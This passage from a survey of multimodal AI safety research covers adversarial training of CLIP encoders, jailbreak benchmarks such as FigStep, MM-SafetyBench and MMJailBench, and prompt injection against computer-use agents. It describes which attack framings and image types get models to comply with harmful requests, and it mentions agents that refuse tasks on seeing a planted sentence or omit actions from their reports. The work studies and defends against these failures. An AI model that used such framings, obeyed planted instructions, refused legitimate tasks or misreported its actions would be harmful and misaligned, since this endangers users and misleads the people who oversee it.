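Croce and colleagues argued that such defences often obstruct the standard attacks without making the model much more robust, and that testing them properly requires an attack designed by hand for each one. They acknowledged that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that it fails.

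Some permitted models still got scores that were too high. One paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for its defence, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks despite using less information, which was a warning sign. AutoAttack now flags cases where Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, and the leaderboard also lists any lower result found by outside researchers.

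The best entries in RobustBench's early rankings all used variants of adversarial training, in which developers find a harmful change to each training image and then adjust the weights so that the model still answers correctly. This usually reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The 30 robust ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean images, an average of 8.5 points below their ordinary counterparts, and 46.7% under attack. The gap might be larger against today's ordinary models, because many of Bunzel's baselines used an older training recipe.

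### TeCoA and FARE

The same approach soon reached vision-language models through CLIP, which supplies the image encoder for LLaVA and many similar models. CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, trained on 400 million image–text pairs so that a picture and a matching description get similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

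TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the image encoder on ImageNet photographs and their category names. In the notation of Schlarmann and colleagues, it minimises

$$\sum_i\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_{y_i}))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}},$$

where $z$ is a changed version of the image $x_i$, $t_k$ is the phrase for category $k$, and $\cos$ measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The inner maximum is the attacker's search. Training then moves the embedding of the changed image towards the phrase for the right category and away from the others. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) credits this use of text with preserving the link between images and language that ordinary adversarial training destroys.

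Schlarmann and colleagues saw two problems with TeCoA. It protects the distinctions between ImageNet's categories but can distort everything else that CLIP has learned. It also ignores the length of an embedding, which LLaVA uses. Their alternative, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. For each training image $x$, it minimises

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $S$ contains every change within the budget. The new encoder $\phi$ must give every changed image nearly the same embedding as the original encoder $\phi_0$ gave the unchanged one. Since the unchanged image is itself one of the permitted versions, a low loss also keeps the new encoder close to the old one on clean images. A developer can therefore swap it into LLaVA without retraining the rest. The training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

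The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on 13 image classification datasets that neither method used in training.

| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

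Both methods improve robustness as the benchmark measures it, but they considerably reduce accuracy on clean images. When FARE is trained at 4/255, its accuracy on these images falls by 12 points on average, and on satellite photographs it falls from 62.6% to 18.3%.

The results also depend heavily on the chosen $\varepsilon$. During training, the search stays within the budget, so the encoder is not trained directly on larger changes. Some protection does extend further, since FARE trained at 2/255 still scores 20.5% at 4/255, but that is less than half its score at the smaller budget. The ranking can also change. When both encoders are trained at 2/255, FARE and TeCoA are practically level under attacks of that size, but TeCoA leads by 6.5 points at 4/255 and FARE leads by seven on clean images. A leaderboard based on only one of these three conditions would therefore mislead developers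 about the other two.

### Robust encoders in full vision-language models

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders in LLaVA-1.5. With the original encoder, the model answered 74.5% of VQAv2 questions correctly on clean images and none after an attack at 4/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it answered 68.3% correctly on clean images and 30.5% under attack. On TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the picture, the drop in clean accuracy was proportionally much larger, about a quarter, from 37.1% to 27.6%.

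FARE looked more robust against targeted attacks. The evaluators tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences on 25 images each, at 4/255. They succeeded every time with the original encoder and never in 150 attempts with FARE trained at 4/255. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 150 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The attacks ran for 10,000 steps. In a separate test with only 500 steps, the attack was much less successful, so a short search could have made a model look more robust than it was.

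*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a more recent paper by Malik, Naseer and Khan, doubled the budget to 8/255 and compared a weaker and a stronger attack. The weaker attack was a single run of an improved PGD. The stronger one used several correct answers as references, then attacked the hardest images again with more precise arithmetic. The paper also tested an encoder that other researchers had trained adversarially from the start on web-scale images and text, rather than adjusting CLIP afterwards. The table shows LLaVA's average accuracy, in percent, on four sets of questions.

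| Image encoder | Clean | 8/255, weaker attack | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Web-scale adversarial encoder | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| Same, with the rest of LLaVA also trained adversarially | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

Both attack columns use the same budget, yet FARE's score falls by almost half when the search improves. A claim of robustness "at 8/255" therefore means little without a description of the attack. FARE had resisted targeted attacks at 4/255, but they again largely succeeded at 8/255.

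The web-scale encoder did better under both attacks and lost less clean accuracy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to its early exposure to attacked images paired with text. They note that FARE has to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings, which limits how robust it can become. Adversarially training LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder cut clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. Accuracy under the stronger attack stayed at zero, presumably because the language model can't recover information that the encoder has lost. Adding random noise to the image just before it enters the model helped the ordinary LLaVA, but not against an attacker who fully adapts to the noise.

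Developers are still building on these encoders. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports a method that beats both TeCoA and FARE on average at 8/255. Its margins over them also show that the ranking of the two older methods depends on the task. FARE scores 6.2 points higher than TeCoA on captioning, measured by CIDEr, which compares captions with human-written ones, but 0.8 percentage points lower on question answering. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach by using CLIP's text encoder to limit how far the image embeddings drift during training.

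### Difficult photographs and misleading labels

Models that are more robust to small pixel changes can be weaker in other ways. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of 22 vision-language models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders, on images that are difficult for other reasons. One set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers consistently got wrong, although people recognise about 90% of them. Another, RTA-100, contains 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a handwritten label naming something else.

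The robust CLIP models scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both lower than standard CLIP. The robust and standard models performed comparably on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A developer who checked only clean ImageNet accuracy and robust accuracy under bounded attacks would have seen a clear improvement and missed the drop on these harder images. Jia and colleagues conclude that robust CLIP does worse than standard CLIP in most of their difficult settings, and that adversarial fine-tuning can amplify such weaknesses.

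The training didn't help with labels because it allowed each pixel value to change by only a few steps out of 255, so its search never produced anything like a white sticker on a black mug, which changes some values by nearly the full range. It is less clear why the models got worse. Jia and colleagues find that robust CLIP spreads its attention more smoothly across the image than standard CLIP but still responds to misleading text. One plausible explanation for the worse results on the difficult photographs is that an encoder trained to ignore tiny pixel differences also loses fine detail that it needs to recognise an unusual object.

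Jia and colleagues' evaluation reports robust CLIP as a group that mixes two training methods, so it doesn't show how much any one encoder changed. They also tested mostly frozen encoders with small added components, which may behave differently from a complete system such as LLaVA. But Schlarmann and colleagues compared versions of the same encoder and found similar results. On ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, toys and other renditions, clean accuracy fell from 87.9% with the original encoder to 80.2% with FARE and 74.3% with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. On a set of car models, it fell from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and 37.9% with TeCoA.

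Robustness to worst-case changes sometimes carries over to other tests. Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers tended to do better on CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary corruptions. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested images optimised to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. At a budget of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 requests when it used the original encoder and 15 when it used FARE. With FARE and an unaltered image, it complied with 13, so the encoder removed most of the attack's effect but did nothing to make the model refuse harmful requests without the attack. Because gains on one test can come with gains or losses on another, developers have to measure each kind of robustness their product needs.

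SigLIP2, a newer encoder from outside the CLIP family, had the best overall results in the April 2026 evaluation. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may explain its lead. If so, ordinary training on more varied data may improve results on difficult photographs more than training against tiny pixel changes does.

### When an attack fails to transfer

Most of the searches above need access to the model's weights. An attacker who wants to fool a closed commercial model can instead try a transfer attack, building an image against open models and hoping it also works on the target. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised images to make models comply with harmful requests, set no tight limit on pixel changes, and used the language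 model Claude 3 Opus as the judge.

An image optimised against a single model always worked on that model, usually within 500 steps. One image was then optimised against each of three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, even with requests that weren't used in the optimisation. It failed on every model outside the group, including those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the attacked models.

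Attacks transferred only between very similar models. When two models started from identical components and one had some extra training data, attacking one raised the other's rate of harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight close relatives of a target raised the target's rate almost to the maximum, except for one target whose connector had first been trained separately. This suggests that a product made by lightly retraining a public model is at greater risk, because an attacker can make close relatives of it too.

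Schaeffer and colleagues' tentative explanation is that there are so many possible images, roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ at 512 by 512 pixels, that even one that works on eight models at once may exploit features that only those eight share.

The attacker's goal also matters. Schlarmann and colleagues made images at 4/255 that spoiled the captions of OpenFlamingo, another model built on CLIP. When they showed these images to LLaVA, its caption score fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5. The shared encoder probably did help here, because spoiling a caption only requires distorting the embedding, while a jailbreak has to steer the language model towards a particular kind of answer.

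A failed transfer test shows that particular images, made by a particular method, didn't work on particular models. It doesn't show that the target is robust, since Schaeffer and colleagues succeeded against every model they attacked directly. They also acknowledge that better transfer methods may exist. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested many methods on image classifiers, using the same source model and the same budget of 16/255. A basic iterative attack fooled the source 99.6% of the time but a different classifier, Swin, only 15.7% of the time. Another method fooled the source 97.5% of the time and Swin 70.9% of the time. Researchers have also claimed image jailbreaks that transfer between some open vision-language models, though under different test conditions.

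Transfer tests are especially weak evidence for a defence, because the attacker has optimised the images against a different model. Schlarmann and colleagues optimised images against the ordinary LLaVA, then showed them to LLaVA with FARE trained at 4/255. The defended model's caption score was 105.3, about the same as on clean images. When they attacked the defended model directly with the same pixel budget, its score was 40.9.

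## Benchmarks of harmful requests and planted instructions

A refusal benchmark tests whether a multimodal model refuses to help with harmful requests. Its designers list harmful aims, such as producing a convincing scam, and turn each one into an input that combines text with an image. A judge then decides whether each response helps with the aim. The results are usually summarised as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of responses judged to help.

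In some tests the image shows the harmful request as written words, and in others it shows an object that the question doesn't name. The image may also make the request look legitimate, or be unrelated to it, in which case any jailbreak is in the text. Researchers can create most of these inputs without access to the model's weights, so they can test closed commercial models without relying on attacks to transfer from other models.

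### The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024

The first refusal benchmarks tested whether the safety training that a vision-language model inherits from its language model still worked when part of the request was an image.

For *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited. They picked out the key phrase in each question, usually a dangerous object or activity, and made three images of it: a generated picture, the phrase in black letters on white, and the two together. This gave 5,040 image-question pairs. The text of each question refers to the image instead of stating the key phrase, which limits visual leakage because the model must read the image to know what the question is about.

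The table gives the ASR, in percent, for the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The first two rows are averages of the published results for each scenario.

| Scenarios | Text only | Generated picture | Words in image | Picture and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight on harmful conduct, such as fraud and malware | 11.4 | 16.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Five on politics and professional advice | 88.4 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
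| All 13 | 41.0 | 45.4 | 71.5 | 72.1 |

The overall average combines two different kinds of result. In the political scenarios, a response counted as unsafe if the model expressed an opinion, and in the legal, financial and health scenarios it counted as unsafe without a disclaimer and a risk warning. LLaVA failed these tests nearly every time, even without an image. In the scenarios about harmful conduct, it usually gave no harmful answer to the question alone, and adding the image made its ASR almost five times as high. Nearly all of that increase came from the words written in the image, since a generated picture alone added less than five percentage points.

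Liu and colleagues also noticed that some models had a low ASR because they hadn't understood the question, so they added a refusal rate, the share of responses in which the model declines. IDEFICS, an open model, was safe because it produced irrelevant text, while LLaVA-1.5 rarely refused anything. A short instruction to reject harmful questions cut LLaVA's ASR from 77.3% to 15.7% on a subset of 168 questions. The benchmark contains only questions its designers wanted refused, so this result doesn't show how often the instruction would make the model refuse harmless questions.

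Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, put the whole harmful request into the image. They wrote 500 harmful questions on 10 topics with GPT-4's help, rendered each as a picture of text, and added a neutral written instruction that would pass any safety check on its own. They assumed that the attacker was an ordinary user who sends one message and can't see inside the model. The average attack success rate on six open models was 82.5%. Three simple defences failed to stop the attack: a tool that detects text in images, random noise, and a change to the model's standing instructions. Gong and colleagues concluded that these models had learned to read text in images but not to refuse harmful requests written there.

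They also gave a useful definition of a jailbreak. Let $Q$ be a forbidden request, $Q^{\text{jail}}$ the altered version, $M$ the model, and $O$ a perfect test of whether a response serves the request. The alteration is a jailbreak if

$$\Pr\big[O(Q,M(Q^{\text{jail}}))=1\big]>\Pr\big[O(Q,M(Q))=1\big].$$

An ASR estimates only the left-hand side. Without the success rate of the plain request, a reader can't tell how much the attack contributed.

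Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *JailBreakV* to test whether text jailbreaks written for language models also work on multimodal ones. They generated 89,940 jailbreak prompts, ran them on eight language models and kept the 5,000 that succeeded on the most models. They paired each prompt separately with a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated picture on the topic, which made 20,000 test cases. Another 8,000 cases used image attacks, including FigStep.

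On 10 open multimodal models, the text jailbreaks had a high attack success rate whichever image accompanied them, so a defence that inspected only images would have missed them. But the success rates are for the strongest prompts from a large pool, so they're a poor guide to how often a typical text jailbreak would work. The 20,000 cases also contain only 5,000 different prompts.

### Comparing attacks and defences together

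Early papers each used their own requests, models and judge, so their success rates weren't comparable. For example, the FigStep attack's success rate against LLaVA-1.5 is 84% in one later benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, but 50.5% with a different judge. It is 15.5% in another benchmark that uses other requests and a stricter definition of success.

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks and four defences on six open models. Every attack started from the same 200 requests, taken from the existing HarmBench collection. Three of the attacks, including FigStep and the MM-SafetyBench method, put harmful content into a new image, while the other three optimise pixel changes. GPT-4 and HarmBench's own classifier both judged the responses. A separate test of ordinary tasks, MM-Vet, measured how much each defence reduced the models' usefulness.

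No attack was best on every model. According to the classifier, FigStep succeeded 42% of the time on Qwen-VL, while no optimised image exceeded 13%. On the larger version of MiniGPT-4, FigStep succeeded 11.5% of the time and the optimised images 44% to 65%. MiniGPT-4 resisted FigStep because it misread the input as a request to draw a picture and apologised that it couldn't, not because it had good safety training. InstructBLIP just repeated the words in the image. Weng and colleagues suggest that models with better visual understanding are more exposed to such attacks.

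The two judges also ranked the attacks differently, partly because GPT-4 tended to count a description of a harmful image as a successful attack even when the model hadn't answered the request.

Weng and colleagues report no success rate for the plain requests with an unaltered image, the right-hand side of the definition above. Without it, the LLaVA-1.5 results for optimised images are hard to interpret. In one of the attacks, loosening the limit on pixel changes from 16 to 64 and then removing it lowered the ASR from 58.5% to 51% and 48.5%. If the pixel changes were causing the model to comply, a looser limit should have raised the ASR. The images came from an attack on a different model, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that such images rarely transfer, so LLaVA may have complied with many of these requests even with an unaltered image.

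The defence results are easier to interpret because they include the undefended model. VLGuard, a set of extra safety training data, reduced every attack's ASR to zero on two LLaVA models, but lowered FigStep's ASR on Qwen-VL only from 42% to 33%. AdaShield, which adds a protective instruction to the input, reduced FigStep's ASR on Qwen-VL to zero. Two methods that try to detect attacks harmed ordinary performance. JailGuard, which compares the model's responses to altered copies of the input, lowered Qwen-VL's MM-Vet score from 0.49 to 0.25. CIDER, which removes noise from the image and checks whether its relation to the text changes, lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 0.31 to 0.19. Weng and colleagues describe AdaShield's effect on usefulness as minimal or positive, which fits the results for most of the models, but AdaShield halved LLaVA-1.5's score.

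*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, December 2025) extended this approach to 13 attacks and 15 defences, with newly generated requests in 50 categories of risk. The experiments cover 10 open and 8 closed models. Of these 18, 16 faced the same eight attacks, none of which needs access to the weights. Each request is a question, an order or a statement. It's unclear which form is most dangerous, because the answer is orders in the paper's text but questions in a figure caption.

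Scoring is the main innovation. Each response gets a harmfulness score $H$ from 1 to 10, a score $A$ from 1 to 5 for how well it fulfils the request, and a score $D$ from 1 to 5 for its level of detail. The published rules reduce to

$$J=\mathbf{1}\{H\ge 3,\ A\ge 3,\ D\ge 3\},$$

where $J=1$ marks a successful jailbreak. A vague answer to a harmful request therefore counts as a failure, whether the model held back the details or didn't know them. The ASR still ignores how serious a success is. A response with a harmfulness of 3 counts the same as one with 10, so a reader worried about catastrophic misuse has to look at the separate harmfulness scores.

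The extra scores help to distinguish a refusal from a misunderstanding. One attack, MML, disguises the request so that the model has to decode it. Its ASR was 52.2% on Qwen3-VL-Plus, 50.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.3% on GPT-5, 7.5% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.3% on DeepSeek-VL2. The rate on DeepSeek-VL2 was most likely so low because the model couldn't decode the request, not because it was safer than the others. FigStep succeeded on it 44.5% of the time, and the model's responses to MML averaged 1.19 out of 5 for fulfilling the request, well below Claude's 2.27, although Claude rarely complied either.

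Jia and colleagues also used GPT-4o to test the defences that work outside a model. The table shows the ASR (%) for five of these defences. The CS-DJ attack fills the image with distracting smaller pictures, and the HIMRD attack splits the harmful aim between image and text.

| Defence | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 9.7 | 56.6 | 12.9 |
| AdaShield-S (adds an instruction) | 9.1 | 1.3 | 37.9 | 1.4 |
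| JailGuard (compares altered copies) | 3.1 | 9.1 | 56.1 | 10.1 |
| CIDER (checks image against text) | 3.2 | 9.2 | 55.5 | 10.1 |
| QGuard (screens the input) | 18.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| MLLM-Protector (screens the response) | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

JailGuard and CIDER nearly stop CS-DJ but do almost nothing against MML, and for QGuard and MLLM-Protector it's the other way round. A developer who had tested against only one of these attacks could easily have chosen the wrong defence. Since all the requests are harmful, it's unclear from the table whether QGuard achieves its 0.1% by recognising MML or by blocking unusual inputs in general. The ordinary tasks in MMJ-Bench show why this distinction matters. The attacks in the table are also static.

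### MMJailBench

The success rate of a complete attack doesn't show why the attack worked. A FigStep input differs from a plain request in its wording, its use of an image and where the instruction appears, and any of these could be responsible. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) separated these factors by varying one at a time.

The benchmark starts with 272 harmful aims in nine areas, from cyber abuse to sexual content. Each aim appears in six framings that change only the wording: academic analysis, a system role, a story, computer code, a structure to complete, and a discussion that claims to promote safety. Each aim is also paired with five kinds of relevant image, which show danger, a work scenario, a professional role, an identity credential or an authorisation document. The instruction appears either as ordinary text or as text within the image. Every combination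 occurs once, which gives $272\times6\times5\times2=16{,}320$ items. Testing 16 models on every item produced 261,120 responses.

This arrangement, a factorial design, makes the comparisons fair. The ASR for a framing $t$ is

$$\text{ASR}(t)=\frac{1}{272\times5\times2}\sum_{h,v,c}J(h,t,v,c),$$

where $h$ is the aim, $v$ the kind of image, $c$ the way the instruction arrives, and $J$ equals 1 if the judge counts the response as a success. Each framing meets exactly the same aims, images and carriers, so a difference between two framings can't come from one of them having easier aims.

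GPT-5 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. The average attack success rate ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 8.96% and Gemini 3 Flash at 30.50%. Across all models, requests about abusing AI agents and automation succeeded 58.8% of the time, compared with 26.7% for requests about unlicensed medical and legal advice.

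#### Wording

For most models, framing affected the ASR far more than the kind of image or the way the instruction arrived. The table shows the ASR for each framing, in percent, and its first column of figures averages the published results for the 16 models.

| Framing | All 16 models | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Grok 4 Fast | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 64.4 | 54.9 | 52.5 | 10.0 |
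| Structure to complete | 60.0 | 47.2 | 74.2 | 32.1 |
| Academic analysis | 57.3 | 35.6 | 66.4 | 5.4 |
| Computer code | 37.4 | 40.7 | 24.1 | 2.5 |
| Claimed safety purpose | 31.7 | 19.6 | 43.1 | 3.3 |
| System role | 23.0 | 50.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 45.6 | 41.4 | 44.0 | 8.9 |

LLaVA-OneVision and Grok have similar average attack success rates but need different fixes. Attacks that use the system role succeed half the time on LLaVA-OneVision but hardly ever on Grok, while Grok is much weaker when asked to complete a structure. Claude's average is about 9%, but one framing works on almost a third of the items, and an attacker who knew this would use it every time.

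An average over combinations also understates what a persistent attacker could achieve. Each aim has 60 combinations, and the published range for GPT-5 implies that the most successful aim worked in only eight more combinations than the least successful. The roughly 350 successful attacks on GPT-5 must therefore be spread over at least 44 of the 272 aims. An attacker who tried every combination would have got harmful help with at least 16% of the aims, even though the average ASR was 2.17%.

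#### Images

Wang and colleagues also ran a test with control images and with no image. The attack success rate was 34.77% without an image and 47.73% with an authorisation document, an increase of 12.96 points. Identity credentials added 10.47 points and pictures of danger added 8.45. A blank image added only 2.19 points, and random noise and nature photographs added less than one point each. The content of the image therefore mattered much more than its presence.

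Wang and colleagues emphasise that models seem to trust signs of authority, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that relevant images matter. In the control test, a picture of danger, which confers no authority, produced about two thirds of the increase that the authorisation document did. In the main benchmark, whose figures differ somewhat, authorisation documents averaged an ASR of 46.7% and pictures of danger 45.3%. The documents had the highest ASR of the five image types on eight models and the lowest on two, including Gemini 3 Flash. One image generator made the documents and credentials while another made the other three types, and the documents also contain readable text. Either difference could explain the 1.4-point gap between the averages.

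They looked for an explanation inside Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter open model. Its internal representations of inputs with authorisation documents and inputs with pictures of danger grew further apart in the later layers, and held-out examples showed the same difference. This shows that the model distinguishes the two kinds of image, but not that the distinction causes it to comply.

#### Instructions inside images

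Instructions inside images succeeded less often than ordinary text, 40.59% of the time against 50.70%. Models sometimes misread the images, so Wang and colleagues also calculated the rate among inputs that the model had understood:

$$\text{CASR}=\frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N-N_{\text{mismatch}}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses and $N_{\text{mismatch}}$ the number in which the model misunderstood the task. The corrected rates are 42.34% and 50.89%, so misunderstanding the task explains only about a sixth of the gap.

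The corrected average describes most models poorly. The gap was 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision, 34.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 for Gemini 3 Flash, and the published totals imply that all three complied more often with ordinary text than with instructions in images. The other 13 models had an average gap of about three points, and some of them must have complied more often with instructions in images.

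These results don't contradict the FigStep experiments of 2023. Gong and colleagues compared an image of text with a plain written question, whereas the written version in MMJailBench already includes a relevant image and one of six framings chosen to weaken refusals. The newer result shows that moving an instruction into an image doesn't always make an attack stronger. It may also reflect better safety training for text in images, but testing that would require running old and new models on the same items.

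#### Templates and the judge

Each framing has a single template, with a space for the aim. The ASR for "story" therefore measures only one way of asking for a story, and a different wording might succeed more or less often. Wang and colleagues describe the templates as probes and don't claim that they cover all jailbreaks. A developer could train a model to refuse these six patterns without making it safer against a seventh, and an attacker could revise the wording after each refusal.

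GPT-5 is both the judge and the model with the lowest ASR. Its scores agreed closely with those of human experts, and the overall ASR they gave was only 0.3 points higher than the experts'. But GPT-5 produced just one sixteenth of the responses, so leniency towards its own answers would hardly affect the overall agreement. Having a second judge score those answers would show whether GPT-5 was lenient, with little extra work.

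Wang and colleagues provide a 1,500-item sample for regular testing, with the same balance of areas, framings, images and carriers as the full benchmark. Its ASRs differed from the full benchmark's by 0.79 points on average and 3.53 at most. The sample is accurate enough to catch a large regression, but not to rank models whose scores are close.

### Instructions planted on a screen

Some multimodal models, called agents, can operate a computer. An agent receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and receives a new screenshot showing the result. When a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices, one hotel's page might contain a prompt injection, such as a planted instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger.

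Gong and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from their own attack, FigStep, by how the text and the image relate. In FigStep, the written instruction is to carry out what the image shows, whereas in a prompt injection the two conflict and the test is which one the model follows. The agent should therefore ignore the planted sentence and finish comparing the prices, rather than refuse. An agent that stops whenever it sees a suspicious sentence protects the user's emails but lets anyone who can write on a web page prevent it from working. A good test therefore records both whether the attacker succeeded and whether the user's task was completed, and runs the same tasks without an attack for comparison.

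An agent's written output is weak evidence of what it did. It may report that it found hotels but omit that it also sent an email, or it may say it will forward emails and then fail to find the right button. Evaluators can instead run the agent on a virtual computer with copies of websites and check afterwards whether an email was sent. A program can often do this check without a language model as judge.

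An attempted attack is one in which the agent starts to follow the planted instruction, and a completed attack is one in which it achieves the attacker's goal. The two rates are related by

$$\Pr(\text{completed})=\Pr(\text{attempted})\times\Pr(\text{completed}\mid\text{attempted}).$$

The first factor on the right measures how easily the agent is misled, and the second mostly measures its skill. Suppose an older agent attempts 60 of 100 attacks and completes 12, while a newer one attempts 30 and completes 24. The newer agent is misled half as often but completes twice as many attacks, because it is better at using a computer. A user deciding whether to run an agent today should care most about completed attacks, but a developer should also watch attempts, since a completion rate that is low because the agent is clumsy will rise as the agent improves. Weng and colleagues found the same problem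 in MiniGPT-4, which resisted FigStep because it misunderstood the attack.

Partial attacks make it harder to count how often attacks succeed. An agent that types a password into a stranger's web form but never submits it has not completed the attack, but the password may still leak because some websites record what visitors type before they submit it. Evaluators need to decide before the test which intermediate steps count as harm.

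### Sound and video

Attackers can also make harmful requests through speech or video. Omni-SafetyBench, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests models that handle sound and video as well as text. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmark presents the same harmful requests through different kinds of input and measures whether the model's safety behaviour is consistent across them.

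Separate refusal rates for text, speech and video don't measure how many requests a model refuses in all three forms. A model that refuses 90% of requests in each form may refuse only 70% in all three if it fails on different requests each time. An attacker free to choose the form could then get help with the other 30%.

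## How leaderboards steer the development of defences

Researchers who publish a new defence usually have to show that it beats existing ones. For image classifiers, RobustBench provides a public ranking. Developers of multimodal defences often publish their own table comparing their method with earlier ones on a handful of shared test sets. These tables work much like a leaderboard, because a lower attack success rate (ASR) on those test sets helps a method get published and copied.

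### How a test set becomes a target

The process usually starts when researchers release a test set that exposes a real weakness, and the first papers on defences against that weakness report scores on it. Later authors need the same set to compare their methods with those scores. Reviewers then come to expect it, and they may suspect that a paper without it is hiding poor results. Authors also try out different settings and keep the ones that improve their scores. The methods that do best become the baselines for the next round, while a method that would have helped against some other attack may never be published. The field can therefore drift towards defences that suit the test even if nobody cheats.

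Four recent papers show which tests have become standard. All four propose defences that work while a model is running, without retraining it:

- SafeCoDe, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, makes a refusal more or less likely in the first few words of a response, depending on a second model's verdict on the input.
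- MoRAS, from Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, estimates how risky a request is and pushes the model's internal state towards a refusal by a matching amount.
- SafeSteer, from Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, scores the candidates for each next word by how harmful they seem and favours the safer ones.
- FlowGuard, from Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, compares what the model predicts from the text, from the image and from both together, and flags unusual combinations.

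The table lists the main tests in each paper. It is a small tally, not a survey of the field.

| Defence | Harmful or hostile inputs | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCoDe | MSSBench, MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, MSTS, HADES | MOSSBench, MSSBench, four sets of ordinary tasks |
| MoRAS | SPA-VL, FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, JOOD, images with optimised pixel changes | Four sets of ordinary tasks, extra over-refusal tests |
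| SafeSteer | MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, VLGuard | VLGuard, MM-Vet |
| FlowGuard | MM-SafetyBench, VLSafe, VLSU | MOSSBench, VLSU, VizWiz |

All four papers use MM-SafetyBench and three use FigStep, both of which date from 2023. To their credit, all four also report results on harmless inputs. Three still test their defences on LLaVA-1.5, also from 2023, because an older model leaves more room to show a large improvement on the usual test. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench without a defence is 37.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.7% for the much newer Qwen3-VL.

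SafeSteer also shows how a test set can shape a method before the final test. Zeng and colleagues used 200 harmful items from MM-SafetyBench's illegal-activity scenario in their exploratory experiments, then left that scenario out of the evaluation. This keeps the same questions from appearing twice, but the other scenarios also present requests as generated pictures and typed words. The 200 harmless items in those experiments came from MM-Vet, which the paper also uses to measure how useful the model remains. On Qwen2.5-VL, SafeSteer lowered the ASR from 15.1% to 1.8% on MM-SafetyBench and from 35.2% to 1.8% on FigStep, which also relies on typed words. These improvements are large, but they are weaker evidence about attacks in other formats.

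Yeon and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training FlowGuard's detector only on harmless images and questions. They argue that any fixed collection of attacks covers too little of what a deployed model will face. The choice of test sets can still influence such a method, because its designers decide which version to publish after seeing the test results.

### Picking the best of many attempts

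Choosing among versions of a defence by their test scores makes the winner look better than it is, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a team tries 20 versions with different settings, and each has a true ASR of 10%. The team tests every version on 500 items. The standard error of each measured rate is

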